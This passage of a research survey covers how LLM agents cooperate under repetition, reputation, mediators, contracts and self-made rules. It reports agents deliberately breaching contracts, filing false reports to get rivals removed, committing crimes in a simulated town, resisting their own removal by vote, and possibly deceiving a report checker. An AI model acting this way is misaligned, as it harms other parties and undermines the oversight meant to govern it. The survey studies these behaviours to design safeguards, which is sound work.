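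| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracting has the best average mainly because it did much better than every other mechanism in the public goods game. It barely beat mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both in the trust game. The averages for repetition and mediation are too close, given how much results vary between games, to say which is better in general.

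An average also doesn't show which agents gained. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than the score for full cooperation, while Claude scored only 0.557. Contracts move points between agents, so an agent that signs too readily can lose points.

### What happened under selection

These averages assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, users would probably switch to the models that earn them more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that do better than average become more common. If x_i is the share of model i in the population and f_i its average payoff against the current mix, its share after one step is

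x_i e^(0.1 f_i) / Σ x_j e^(0.1 f_j),

where the sum runs over all the models. Suppose two models start with half the population each, and one earns 1 point more than the other. Its share rises to 52.5 percent after one step and, if the gap stays the same, to more than 99 percent after fifty. The gap usually changes, because each model's payoff depends on whom it meets. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen had the second-best payoff at the start but the second-worst at the end.

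After 1,000 steps, the average without a mechanism had fallen from 0.072 to 0.021, and GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games, had disappeared. With mechanisms, selection instead raised the average to 0.992 under repetition, 0.999 under contracting and 1.000 under mediation. The researchers could not run this analysis for reputation because partners change every round, so payoffs are not tied to particular match-ups.

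The scores rose because models that handled a mechanism badly became rare, not because any model learned during the simulation. GPT-4o and Qwen, for instance, often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. The result is still encouraging for a designer, because it means that models did better by cooperating. But the simulation could select only among six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others.

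### Why reputation did so badly

The theorem covers all four mechanisms, but they differ in how much an agent has to predict. Once agents have signed a good contract, cooperating is best whatever the others do. This was true of 81 percent of the contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma and 94 percent of those proposed in the public goods game. The agents then only had to choose one good proposal by vote. Under repetition and reputation, an agent should cooperate only if it expects its choice to affect how others treat it later.

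In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it. The reputation results fit this explanation. Agents did worse when they saw more of their partners' history, and they mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 percent of their decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

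Tewolde's other suggestion is that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting the records. The theory of reputation contains several such norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) studies four that can sustain cooperation, and they disagree about how to judge someone who deals with a person of bad reputation:

| Norm | Helping a good person | Refusing a good person | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person |
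|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Suppose Ann cheats someone and Ben then refuses to help her. An observer who follows stern judging approves of Ben, but one who follows image scoring thinks Ben is as bad as Ann and refuses to help him. A third observer may then condemn that refusal. If agents apply different norms, they cannot predict how others will judge them, and punishing a defector becomes risky.

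Language models seem to favour image scoring. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged behaviour in groups of three. Given only a basic prompt, they approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of the reputations involved. In theory, agents that always defect can invade a group that follows this norm, because members who refuse to help them lose their own good reputations. This norm could also explain why models in the reputation games defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners who had defected in the previous round, regardless of why those partners had defected.

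Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by giving all the agents one of the better norms along with the records and checking whether the score rises. Tewolde also cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

A follow-up study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), tested a mechanism that gives agents a score for how similar they are to their partner. The idea is that an agent can expect a near-copy of itself to choose as it does. Most models cooperated when the score was high, but according to Tewolde it made little difference whether the score came from relevant or arbitrary tests. A platform could therefore use a meaningless score to induce cooperation, and a dishonest agent could exploit others by faking a high score.

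### Contracts and mediators for learning agents

Researchers studied contracts and mediators with simpler agents, which learn by trial and error, before anyone tried them on language models. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that any other agent could veto. They proved that if agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. This result is stronger than the later theorem, which guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists.

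However, the agent that proposes the contract gets all the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could require the other agent to transfer 2 points to it on signing. The other agent would end up with 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 3 + 2 = 5. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because the agents are then no longer guaranteed to reach the highest total.

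Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in Cleanup, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only while a river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. No agent would agree to clean without being paid, so the contract had the other agents pay the cleaner for each piece of waste it removed. Ordinary training worked well with two agents but less well with four or eight, because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers then trained agents under random contracts before letting them choose their own. In most of the complex games they tested, these agents did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them for the common good.

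In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators alongside the agents, using Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2009 definition of a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator learned to defect more than 99 percent of the time. Agents with a mediator delegated to it about 96 percent of the time, and it learned to cooperate only when both agents delegated.

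Groups of three or more were harder. Suppose three agents each have 1 point, and the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. A mediator that maximises the total payoff of those who delegate will contribute for them whenever at least two do. The third agent then does better by staying out, because it keeps its own point and gains 4/3 from the pool, whereas it would gain only 1 by joining. The solution was a mediator that contributes only 75 percent of the time when two agents delegate. The outsider's expected gain then falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would gain by joining.

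Ivanov and colleagues added this requirement to the mediator's training. On a scale where full contribution scores 1, scores rose from 0.65 to 0.89 in groups of three and from almost 0 to 0.83 in groups of ten. A mediator meant to help the group can therefore fail almost completely if it is too generous to players who don't use it. The language models' mediators had to avoid the same mistake in the public goods game, where a mediator that contributes for only two of the three players rewards the one who stays out.

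### When nobody enforces the contract

In all these experiments, a program transferred the points automatically, so agents could not break a contract. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed this guarantee in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Each agent played either a customer or a supplier under a written contract to exchange payments and goods over eleven weeks, and could stop paying or delivering at any time. A program played the other role and kept the contract until the agent broke it.

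When each was told to maximise its own payoff, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Making contracts easier to keep did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate.

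Instructing the agents not to break the contract first, or telling them that they would deal with each other again, substantially reduced breaches, to rates between 3 and 13 percent. But the agents also earned less, so an owner who cares only about profit would have reason to leave the instruction out.

How a contract is enforced also affects whether it helps agents cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* had pairs of older models, such as GPT-4.1, cross a board of coloured squares by paying for each other's moves. When each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent when a program enforced the agreed terms, and 46 percent when another language model read the negotiation and decided what the agents had agreed. The agents negotiated about equally good terms with both kinds of contract, but those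 whose contract was interpreted by a language model more often assumed that it covered everything they needed, and so turned down further trades.

### Institutions as points in a design space

Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts all have long histories among people. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter propose a way to map these familiar institutions together with ones that nobody has tried. Each institution gets a record that answers a fixed set of questions:

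- Which positions exist, and who holds them?
- Who has which rights and duties?
- How does the institution allocate things, and who can make an allocation binding?
- What information reaches whom?
- What happens when, and which facts persist?
- Who can start, block or complete each process?
- How does it measure value and settle debts?
- How does it relate to other institutions?

A named institution, such as the auction, then covers a region of the map. Sealed-bid and open auctions can share a rule for choosing the winner but differ in what bidders know. The mechanisms above also differ in only a few answers. Repetition changes the timing, reputation changes the information, a mediator adds a position, and a contract adds duties.

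Gurney and Morstatter demonstrate the idea by copying a worker's skill exactly, which people cannot do. In a simulation, sixteen software agents and their sixteen copies planned routes for customers under three institutions. In one, each copy became an independent supplier. In another, the original owner licensed the copied skill to temporary workers that had no accounts. In the third, a copy became a successor that shared its original's duties but did not inherit its money. The work was identical in all three, but the institutions differed in who owned the skill, who owed the work and who received the payment.

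The simulation shows that a program can run all three institutions, but Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that it provides no evidence about incentives or equilibria. The map deliberately describes institutions separately from their members' behavior. In the terms of section 2, it is a map of rules, and a designer would still have to find out which rules agents would follow. It is most useful for questions the four mechanisms leave open, such as whether a copy of an agent with a bad reputation should inherit that reputation.

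### Who runs the mechanism

Each mechanism requires somebody with the power to set it up. Repetition works only if agents cannot return under a new name, and reputation works only if somebody keeps accurate records. A mediator has to follow its published plan, and a contract needs someone who can penalize a defector. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card", like the documents AI companies release with their models, listing what a mechanism requires and how it has failed in tests.

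Agents also have to believe that the mechanism will run as described. Suppose A thinks a lone defector will lose the 3 points with probability q. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 5 − 3q on average, and cooperating brings 3, so the contract deters A only if q is at least two thirds. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, but it would also give a dishonest operator more to gain by collecting penalties from innocent agents. After signing, agents no longer have to guess what their partner will do, but they have to form an expectation about the operator.

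## Rules that AI agents make for themselves

The agents in section 7 could write their own contracts, but only because researchers asked them to, and a program enforced whatever they signed. Agents also make rules that nobody asked for. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage the files they shared, and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments.

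An investigation after the fact can't establish when such rules formed or what kept them going, so Kumar and colleagues built a setting in which they could watch agents make rules while the agents worked on something else.

### Five agents and one machine

Each of five coding agents has to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. The agents may not take the program apart, so they can learn what it does only by running it, and they all have to use the same machine, one at a time. In the basic setting, an agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and the group does up to four tasks in a row. To get time on the machine, the agents negotiate:

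1. Each agent states which place in the queue it wants, for how long (at most five minutes), and how many credits it will pay.
2. It gives its reasons to the others.
3. It can exchange private messages with them.
4. It casts a ballot that ranks everyone, and a scheduler turns the ballots into a queue.

Time spent waiting in the queue counts against an agent's deadline, but time spent negotiating does not. Agents are prompted to rank each other mainly by price, so any other rule they use is one they added themselves.

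Kumar and colleagues call a rule or commitment an emergent institution if the agents devised it themselves and it affects who gets the machine in later rounds. An agent shows institutional behaviour when it creates, cites or honours such a rule. Giving up first place in return for support in a later round counts, but ranking the highest bidder first doesn't, because that instruction is in the prompt.

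Agents often bid the same amount, and then price doesn't determine their order. In one such case, an agent proposed ranking by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply this rule without discussing it. Another agent later cited "the board's established tie-break" and put itself third. The task number is an arbitrary signal that all the agents can see, like the traffic light in section 2.

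A group of agents running Kimi K3 broke ties by favoring the shorter job, then the nearer deadline, then seniority. In round 31, two agents bid 1,000 credits each. One needed 120 seconds and had about 225 left before its deadline, while the other needed 150 and had 152 left. The agent with the longer job asked for an exception, because going first would let it finish and still leave its rival about 75 seconds, while going second would leave it only 32. The rival replied that it had lost a tie to this agent under the same rule in round 19 and had accepted the result. Two other agents, which had run out of time and had nothing to gain, also supported following the rule.

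By the first agent's count, following the rule wasted about 73 seconds of machine time. The others still treated it as binding, which resembles what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. But this is a single exchange that the researchers chose as an illustration. The agents also could not apply their second tie-break without disclosing their deadlines, which the prompt had told them to keep private.

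To measure how common such behaviour was, Kumar and colleagues had language models sort the negotiation rounds into 21 categories, of which a round could fall into several. These are some of the results for a single task, as percentages of rounds:

| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Concern for reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
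| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The last column is a standard scheduling rule, which the researchers do not count as institutional. All the models used it, but only the four recent large ones regularly traded favours or formed coalitions. More reasoning did not make GPT-5.6 Luna trade favours or form coalitions. Part of the gap may come from how much the models write, since more messages give the judges more to classify. GLM-5.3 used private messages more than seven times as much as Kimi K2.6.

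### What agents remember

Section 3 explained why favours require a future. They also require a memory, since an agent gains nothing from a promise that the other side will have forgotten by the next round. Kumar and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3:

| Behaviour | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 18% of rounds | 0% |
| Forming coalitions | 27% | 0% |
| Loyalty to a coalition | 6% | 0% |
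| Concern for reputation | 6% | 0% |

The prompts make the zeros less surprising. The researchers told agents without a history not to claim or act as though anyone had said anything before. Agents with a history received summaries of older rounds, written by a model instructed to keep promises almost word for word, along with any rule the agents had agreed on for settling ties. The researchers thus discouraged institutions in one condition and helped preserve them in the other. Agents without memory could still have offered future favours, but apparently never did. A cleaner test would give all agents the same prompt and vary only whether the summaries retain promises.

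The arrangements often didn't last. As a run went on, agents traded fewer favours and bid more, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a bidding war. Between the first and last quarters of the run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3.

Kumar and colleagues accept that their own design may explain part of the decline. After each task, a model wrote every agent a report on its performance. The model was instructed to list the strategies that had not led to a finished program and to tell the agent to stop using them. The tasks were so hard that no model finished one on its first attempt. The reports therefore advised agents to abandon nearly everything they had tried, including cooperation.

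In the experiment, agents relied more on tie-breaks and similar rules over time when they could change their bids during a negotiation. They made or cited such rules in 33 percent of cases in the first task and 73 percent in the third. With fixed bids, the figure fell from 48 to 37 percent. The researchers suggest that the agents who could change their bids wanted to avoid endless haggling.

Nobody has yet tested whether a group with these institutions gets more done than one without them or one with a central scheduler. In the experiment so far, agents have kept promises and appealed to precedent, but it is unknown whether they would sanction a member that broke a promise, or defend their rules against one determined to break them.

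The tie-breaks qualify as shared expectations. No designer wrote them into the prompt, and agents used them to predict how the others would vote. But each agent held the expectation as a few lines of text in its record of past rounds. If a summary omits those lines, that agent loses the expectation. Whoever decides what agents remember therefore has a good deal of control over which institutions they can keep.

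### Fishing without laws

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known earlier testbed, to study how language models share a limited resource. In its main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80, and the group can then take 40 without shrinking the stock further. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

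The agents could agree on a limit, but nothing stopped them from exceeding it. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for twelve months in eight of fifteen runs (53.3 percent) across the fishery and two similar scenarios. With most other models, the resource lasted less than two months on average. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk. They also sustained it longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did as they did, which suggests that many had failed to foresee how their catches would affect the group.

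Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established norm could survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, which was instructed to maximise its own profit and had no information about the earlier months. The resource survived in five of fifteen runs, compared with eight without the newcomer, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on the harvest was clearer, with the average total per agent falling from 66 units to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and the others persuaded it to take less. They had no way to penalise it, so a newcomer that ignored them could have kept taking large catches.

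These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may plan better. The setting is still useful because its agreements depend entirely on what agents expect of each other. An agent that limits its catch has to believe the others will do the same.

### Laws that run as programs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets the agents in the fishing community pass laws. After each harvest, the agents discuss possible rules, and each can propose a law written as a short computer program. A checker runs the proposal on a copy of the fishery and rejects it if, for example, it creates resources from nothing. The agents see a summary of the likely effects and then vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or permanently remove a member.

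Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, so five need 35. An agent that catches too little uses up its savings and then starves. Rehm compared communities with and without lawmaking in three lakes, with 40 runs in each condition, divided equally among eight models. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving:

| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
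|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the richest lake, survival was 22.5 percentage points higher with lawmaking (30 runs survived, compared with 21 without it). A gap this large would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 percent. The benefit is therefore plausible but not established. In the poorest lake, lawmaking gave no advantage.

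That lake could feed four agents, so removing one early would have been enough to keep the community intact by Rehm's definition, which requires that nobody starve but allows expulsions. The agents proposed laws to remove members but voted down nearly all of these proposals. Of the 118 bills in this lake whose summaries named who would be removed, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents voted for a bill 6 percent of the time when it would have removed them, and only 18 percent of the time when it would have spared them.

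Two changes helped communities survive. When the agents had a reserve of 100 units that they could distribute by law, 27.5 percent of communities survived, nearly all with all five members. Longer reasoning led to the same survival rate, but every surviving community had removed at least one member.

Rehm then put fixed removal laws to a vote under different conditions. One law passed 8 percent of the time when the summary named the agent to be removed, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the summary named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not overlooked it. In another test in the poorest lake, 34 percent of agents approved their own removal. This rose to 91 percent with an added note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5 percent with a note about self-interest.

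If one sentence can change votes this much, the agents probably had no settled view of what members owe each other. Their laws were also not shared expectations in the sense that GovSim's verbal agreements were. A catch limit in Rehm's fishery binds even an agent that expects everyone else to cheat, because the program applies the limit. The agents only have to trust the program, much as they had to trust the operator of a contract in section 7.

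*Emergence World* (2026) is a simulated town whose laws are written down but not enforced. Its constitution makes assault illegal, and agents can amend it if 70 percent of them agree. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), agents could report a crime at a police station, but the reports had no effect.

Five populations started under the same constitution. Four ran a single model each, and the fifth ran a mixture. All ten agents running Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days amid extreme violence. All ten running GPT-5-mini also died, but with little violence, while all ten running Gemini 3 Flash survived despite a great deal of it. Another population governed itself stably by discussion. Each population had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They still show that a written law can barely constrain behaviour, like the French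 ban on trousers in section 2.

### Constitutions by vote and by search

A designer can have a program search for good rules in advance instead of letting agents make their own. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) developed such a search in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. (This is Ujwal Kumar, who did not work on SCARCE.) The search runs a simulated society under each candidate constitution and scores the outcome. A language model then reads the record of what the agents did and revises the rules. The better versions are carried into the next round, for up to thirty rounds.

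In the simulation, two teams gathered materials for building projects, and every ten turns an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The best constitution scored 0.556 on a scale that rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict. A constitution based on being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332. The search favoured concrete instructions, such as delivering materials at once. Agents following them spent 0.9 percent of their actions on communication, compared with 62.2 percent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

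Some of this improvement has little to do with institutions. An agent working alone would also waste fewer turns if it delivered its materials at once, so the rule is good advice whatever the others do.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares evolved constitutions with ones that agents adopted by vote. Six agents running gpt-oss-120b played a similar building game, a public goods game and a trading game. In the voting condition, the agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose two amendments, and the group decided on them by majority vote. The researchers call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate stage, so the agents voted without discussing the proposals.

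The average scores, out of a possible 0.6 or so, were:

| Game | No constitution | Adopted by vote | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Public goods, contributions lose value | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The evolved rules did best in the building game and the ordinary public goods game. In trading, where much depends on what each agent privately wants, neither kind of constitution made a clear difference.

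The two procedures also produced different kinds of rules. For the public goods game, the search found three short instructions: contribute all ten tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, and announce that you will contribute. For the same game, the highest-scoring constitution that agents adopted by vote set a minimum contribution of 1 percent of a player's wealth, redistributed wealth when inequality was high, and created an emergency relief fund.

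None of the thirty constitutions adopted by vote required agents to punish each other at their own expense, but 29 of them included penalties of some kind, such as cutting the resources of members who contributed too little. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. However, the agents seem to have been willing to threaten sanctions as long as none of them had to give anything up to carry them out. They left enforcement to an overseer or to "automatic" adjustments, but nothing in the simulation carried out the penalties.

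This could be second-order free-riding in rule-making, but a simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The standard prompt for proposing amendments did not mention punishment, while the prompt that guided the search listed it as a possible action and explained the players' social dilemma. Also, only the ten public goods runs included a dedicated punishment action. To test for reluctance, researchers would have to give voters the same information as the search and see whether they still avoided the rule.

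It is also unclear how much the evolved punishment rule helped, because agents spent no tokens on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them contribute, or they may have just followed the instruction to contribute ten tokens.

In the version shown in the last row of the table, the program multiplied contributions by 0.75 before sharing them out, instead of the usual 1.5, so every contribution left the group poorer. Agents under the evolved constitution kept contributing and did worse than agents with no rules at all. Agents who voted on their own rules did best, since they could see the new conditions.

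With six players, an agent that contributed ten tokens got back 10 × 0.75 / 6 = 1.25, a loss of 8.75. If it contributed nothing and the other five each spent a token to punish it, it would lose 15. Fear of punishment could therefore have sustained this pointless rule, as Boyd and Richerson's theory in section 5 allows. Obedience to the prompt seems more likely, because in the ordinary game the rules adopted by vote also raised scores a little, although nobody enforced their penalties. Removing the punishment rule but keeping the instruction to contribute would show which explanation is right.

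### Learned from people or from each other

Language models are trained on text about many human institutions, so a rule that appears in a simulation may come mostly from that text rather than from what happened there. One constitution for the trading game put underperforming traders on a "performance improvement plan", a phrase used by personnel departments. Rehm's voters were also more reluctant to expel a peer when told that removal required evidence and a prior warning than when told that the peer would die. Their reactions seem to come more from human ideas about fair procedure than from their experience of fishing.

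Familiar games make the problem worse. Anagnou and Salge point out that a model told it is playing a public goods game will probably recognise the game from its training data. Niranjani and colleagues' prompt opened with almost exactly those words. The model may then contribute because its training data included how such experiments usually turn out.

This objection applies less to SCARCE, because its auction is not a standard game. But textbooks on computer scheduling cover many of the rules its agents used, including shortest job first. The agents themselves contributed agreement on which rule applied to them. One agent broke a tie by order of arrival, while another rejected arrival order because no earlier round had established it as a tie-break. Researchers could measure this contribution with Anagnou and Salge's third test from section 4, by checking whether groups running the same model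 settle on different tie-breaks.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) suggests that training prepares models better for the start of an interaction than for its later course. In a public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people did in the first round. People's contributions tend to fall in later rounds, and the option to punish raises them. The models' contributions did not fall, and the option to punish lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible.

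## Abuse of enforcement and how to withstand it

When punishing is burdensome, members leave it to others (the second-order free-riding described in section 5). A designer can make it easy by letting any member report a violation to a platform, which then carries out the penalty. But then a member can also easily get an innocent rival punished by filing a false report.

### False reports

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments to see how language models use this power. In one, agents advertised products on social media and simulated users voted for the best post. In another, pairs of agents competed as chatbots to give the better answer to the same request. In the third, agents fished a shared lake, as in GovSim. Each environment had written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent could report another. At first, a single report removed the target,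 which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each group were badly behaved. The researchers produced some of these by fine-tuning existing models, or training them further, on a narrow set of examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing. The good agents received the same amount of extra training on sound advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain the difference in behaviour.

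The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports against competitors, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate rivals. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a second model.

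In the fishing environment, the same kind of selfish agent filed mostly accurate reports. An advertiser gains from losing any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of whoever takes the most fish, so selfish fishers had a reason to report real violators. But agents that the researchers had prompted to win at all costs reported each other so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

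### Making reports harder to abuse

The simplest remedy is to check reports. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reasons, and the platform removed the accused only if the model confirmed the violation. This improved results, but every report required a check. An agent that filed a false report could also try again in the next round without penalty.

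In the next setup, the platform removed any agent whose report failed the check. This discourages false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. An honest reporter could also be removed because the small model misjudged a correct report.

A milder approach gives less weight to reporters with a poor record. If v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed and f the number it has rejected, the agent's reputation is

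(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The platform adds up the reputations of the agents that report the same target and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough, but an agent with a worse record needs support from others. A program does this, so agents don't have to interpret each other's records, which they did badly in the reputation games of section 7.

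An agent can still abuse this rule by mixing true reports with false ones. Two valid reports for every false one keep its reputation at 2/3 forever. Ye and Steinhardt's last remedy makes each false report count more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)), with k = 3.

Suppose an agent has filed 4 valid and 4 false reports. Under the simple rule its reputation is 6/11, or about 0.55, and two reports from such agents still trigger a check. Under the escalating rule the false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30, so its reputation is 6/37, or about 0.16, and it takes five such reports to trigger a check. The number of valid reports an agent needs to stay at 2/3 also rises much faster:

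| False reports filed | Valid reports needed, simple rule | Valid reports needed, escalating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

Ye and Steinhardt scored each version by how many violators it removed relative to innocent agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With fine-tuned bad agents, the scores were:

| Version | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
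|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weight reports, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The researchers also tested three kinds of bad agents created by prompting, which made 12 settings in all. The escalating rule ranked first or second in 11 of them, and first in four. Removing false reporters came first in five, all with prompts that had suggested or ordered abuse of the reporting system, but it also had the worst result of any version, the 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots. The escalating rule is therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

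Over a longer period, the escalating rule would also ruin the reputations of honest agents. Suppose an agent is right in 95 percent of its reports. After 100 reports, 5 of them false, its reputation is 97/143, or about 0.68. After 1,000 reports, 50 of them false, its reputation is 952/4,778, or about 0.20. The simple rule would leave it at about 0.95. The experiments were probably too short for this to matter, but a platform that runs for months would have to stop counting old mistakes after a while.

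Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checker. Their groups also had fixed membership, so an agent with a ruined reputation could not return as a newcomer with the starting score of 2/3.

### A town without enforcement

A platform would depend less on reports if it made forbidden actions impossible. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin compared this approach with punishment in four studies. They used their own version of *Emergence World*, the simulated town from section 8.

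In the original town, ten agents lived for 15 simulated days among more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. They had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, and over 120 tools for talking, voting, writing and moving around. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings. The town's rules forbade all three but were not enforced. Fortune (2026) reported that the population running Grok committed 183 crimes before it died out. The published figures describe one representative run per population. The town's creators say that repeated runs differed in their numbers but had similar outcomes.

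When all ten agents ran Grok, 4.6 percent of their actions broke the rules, compared with 0.4 percent for the Grok agents in a mixed population. The mixed population had only three Grok agents, so this is at most weak evidence that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are present.

### Refusing crimes and punishing them

The software behind Emergence World isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from its published prompts, rules and logs. Their version had 39 tools and ran for two or three simulated days. All ten agents ran a newer Grok model, because the Grok population had been the most violent in the original. The researchers registered their hypotheses before the main runs of each study and published all 79 of those runs.

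The researchers were testing CoordX, a protocol that two of them had designed. Under CoordX, every action is an entry in a shared record, digitally signed to prove which agent made it. The record can support both prevention, in which a fixed rule rejects a forbidden action before it takes effect, and deterrence, in which the action goes ahead and the record is later used as proof against the offender.

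The first study tested prevention. In three runs with the rule in place, agents committed no crimes, and the software blocked 87 attempts. Signing every action without a rule made no meaningful difference. Even with prevention, one of the three populations collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

In another version, the rule allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these runs, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then began punching each other. A rule that blocks only the most common offence may just lead agents to commit another.

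The second study compared prevention with deterrence. In one version of deterrence, a report succeeded only with the probability that police in New South Wales start legal proceedings over such a crime, from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The totals over five runs were:

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
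|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Forbidden actions refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90 percent of the crimes in this study. Sanctions did not reduce the total, but the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions were possible. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

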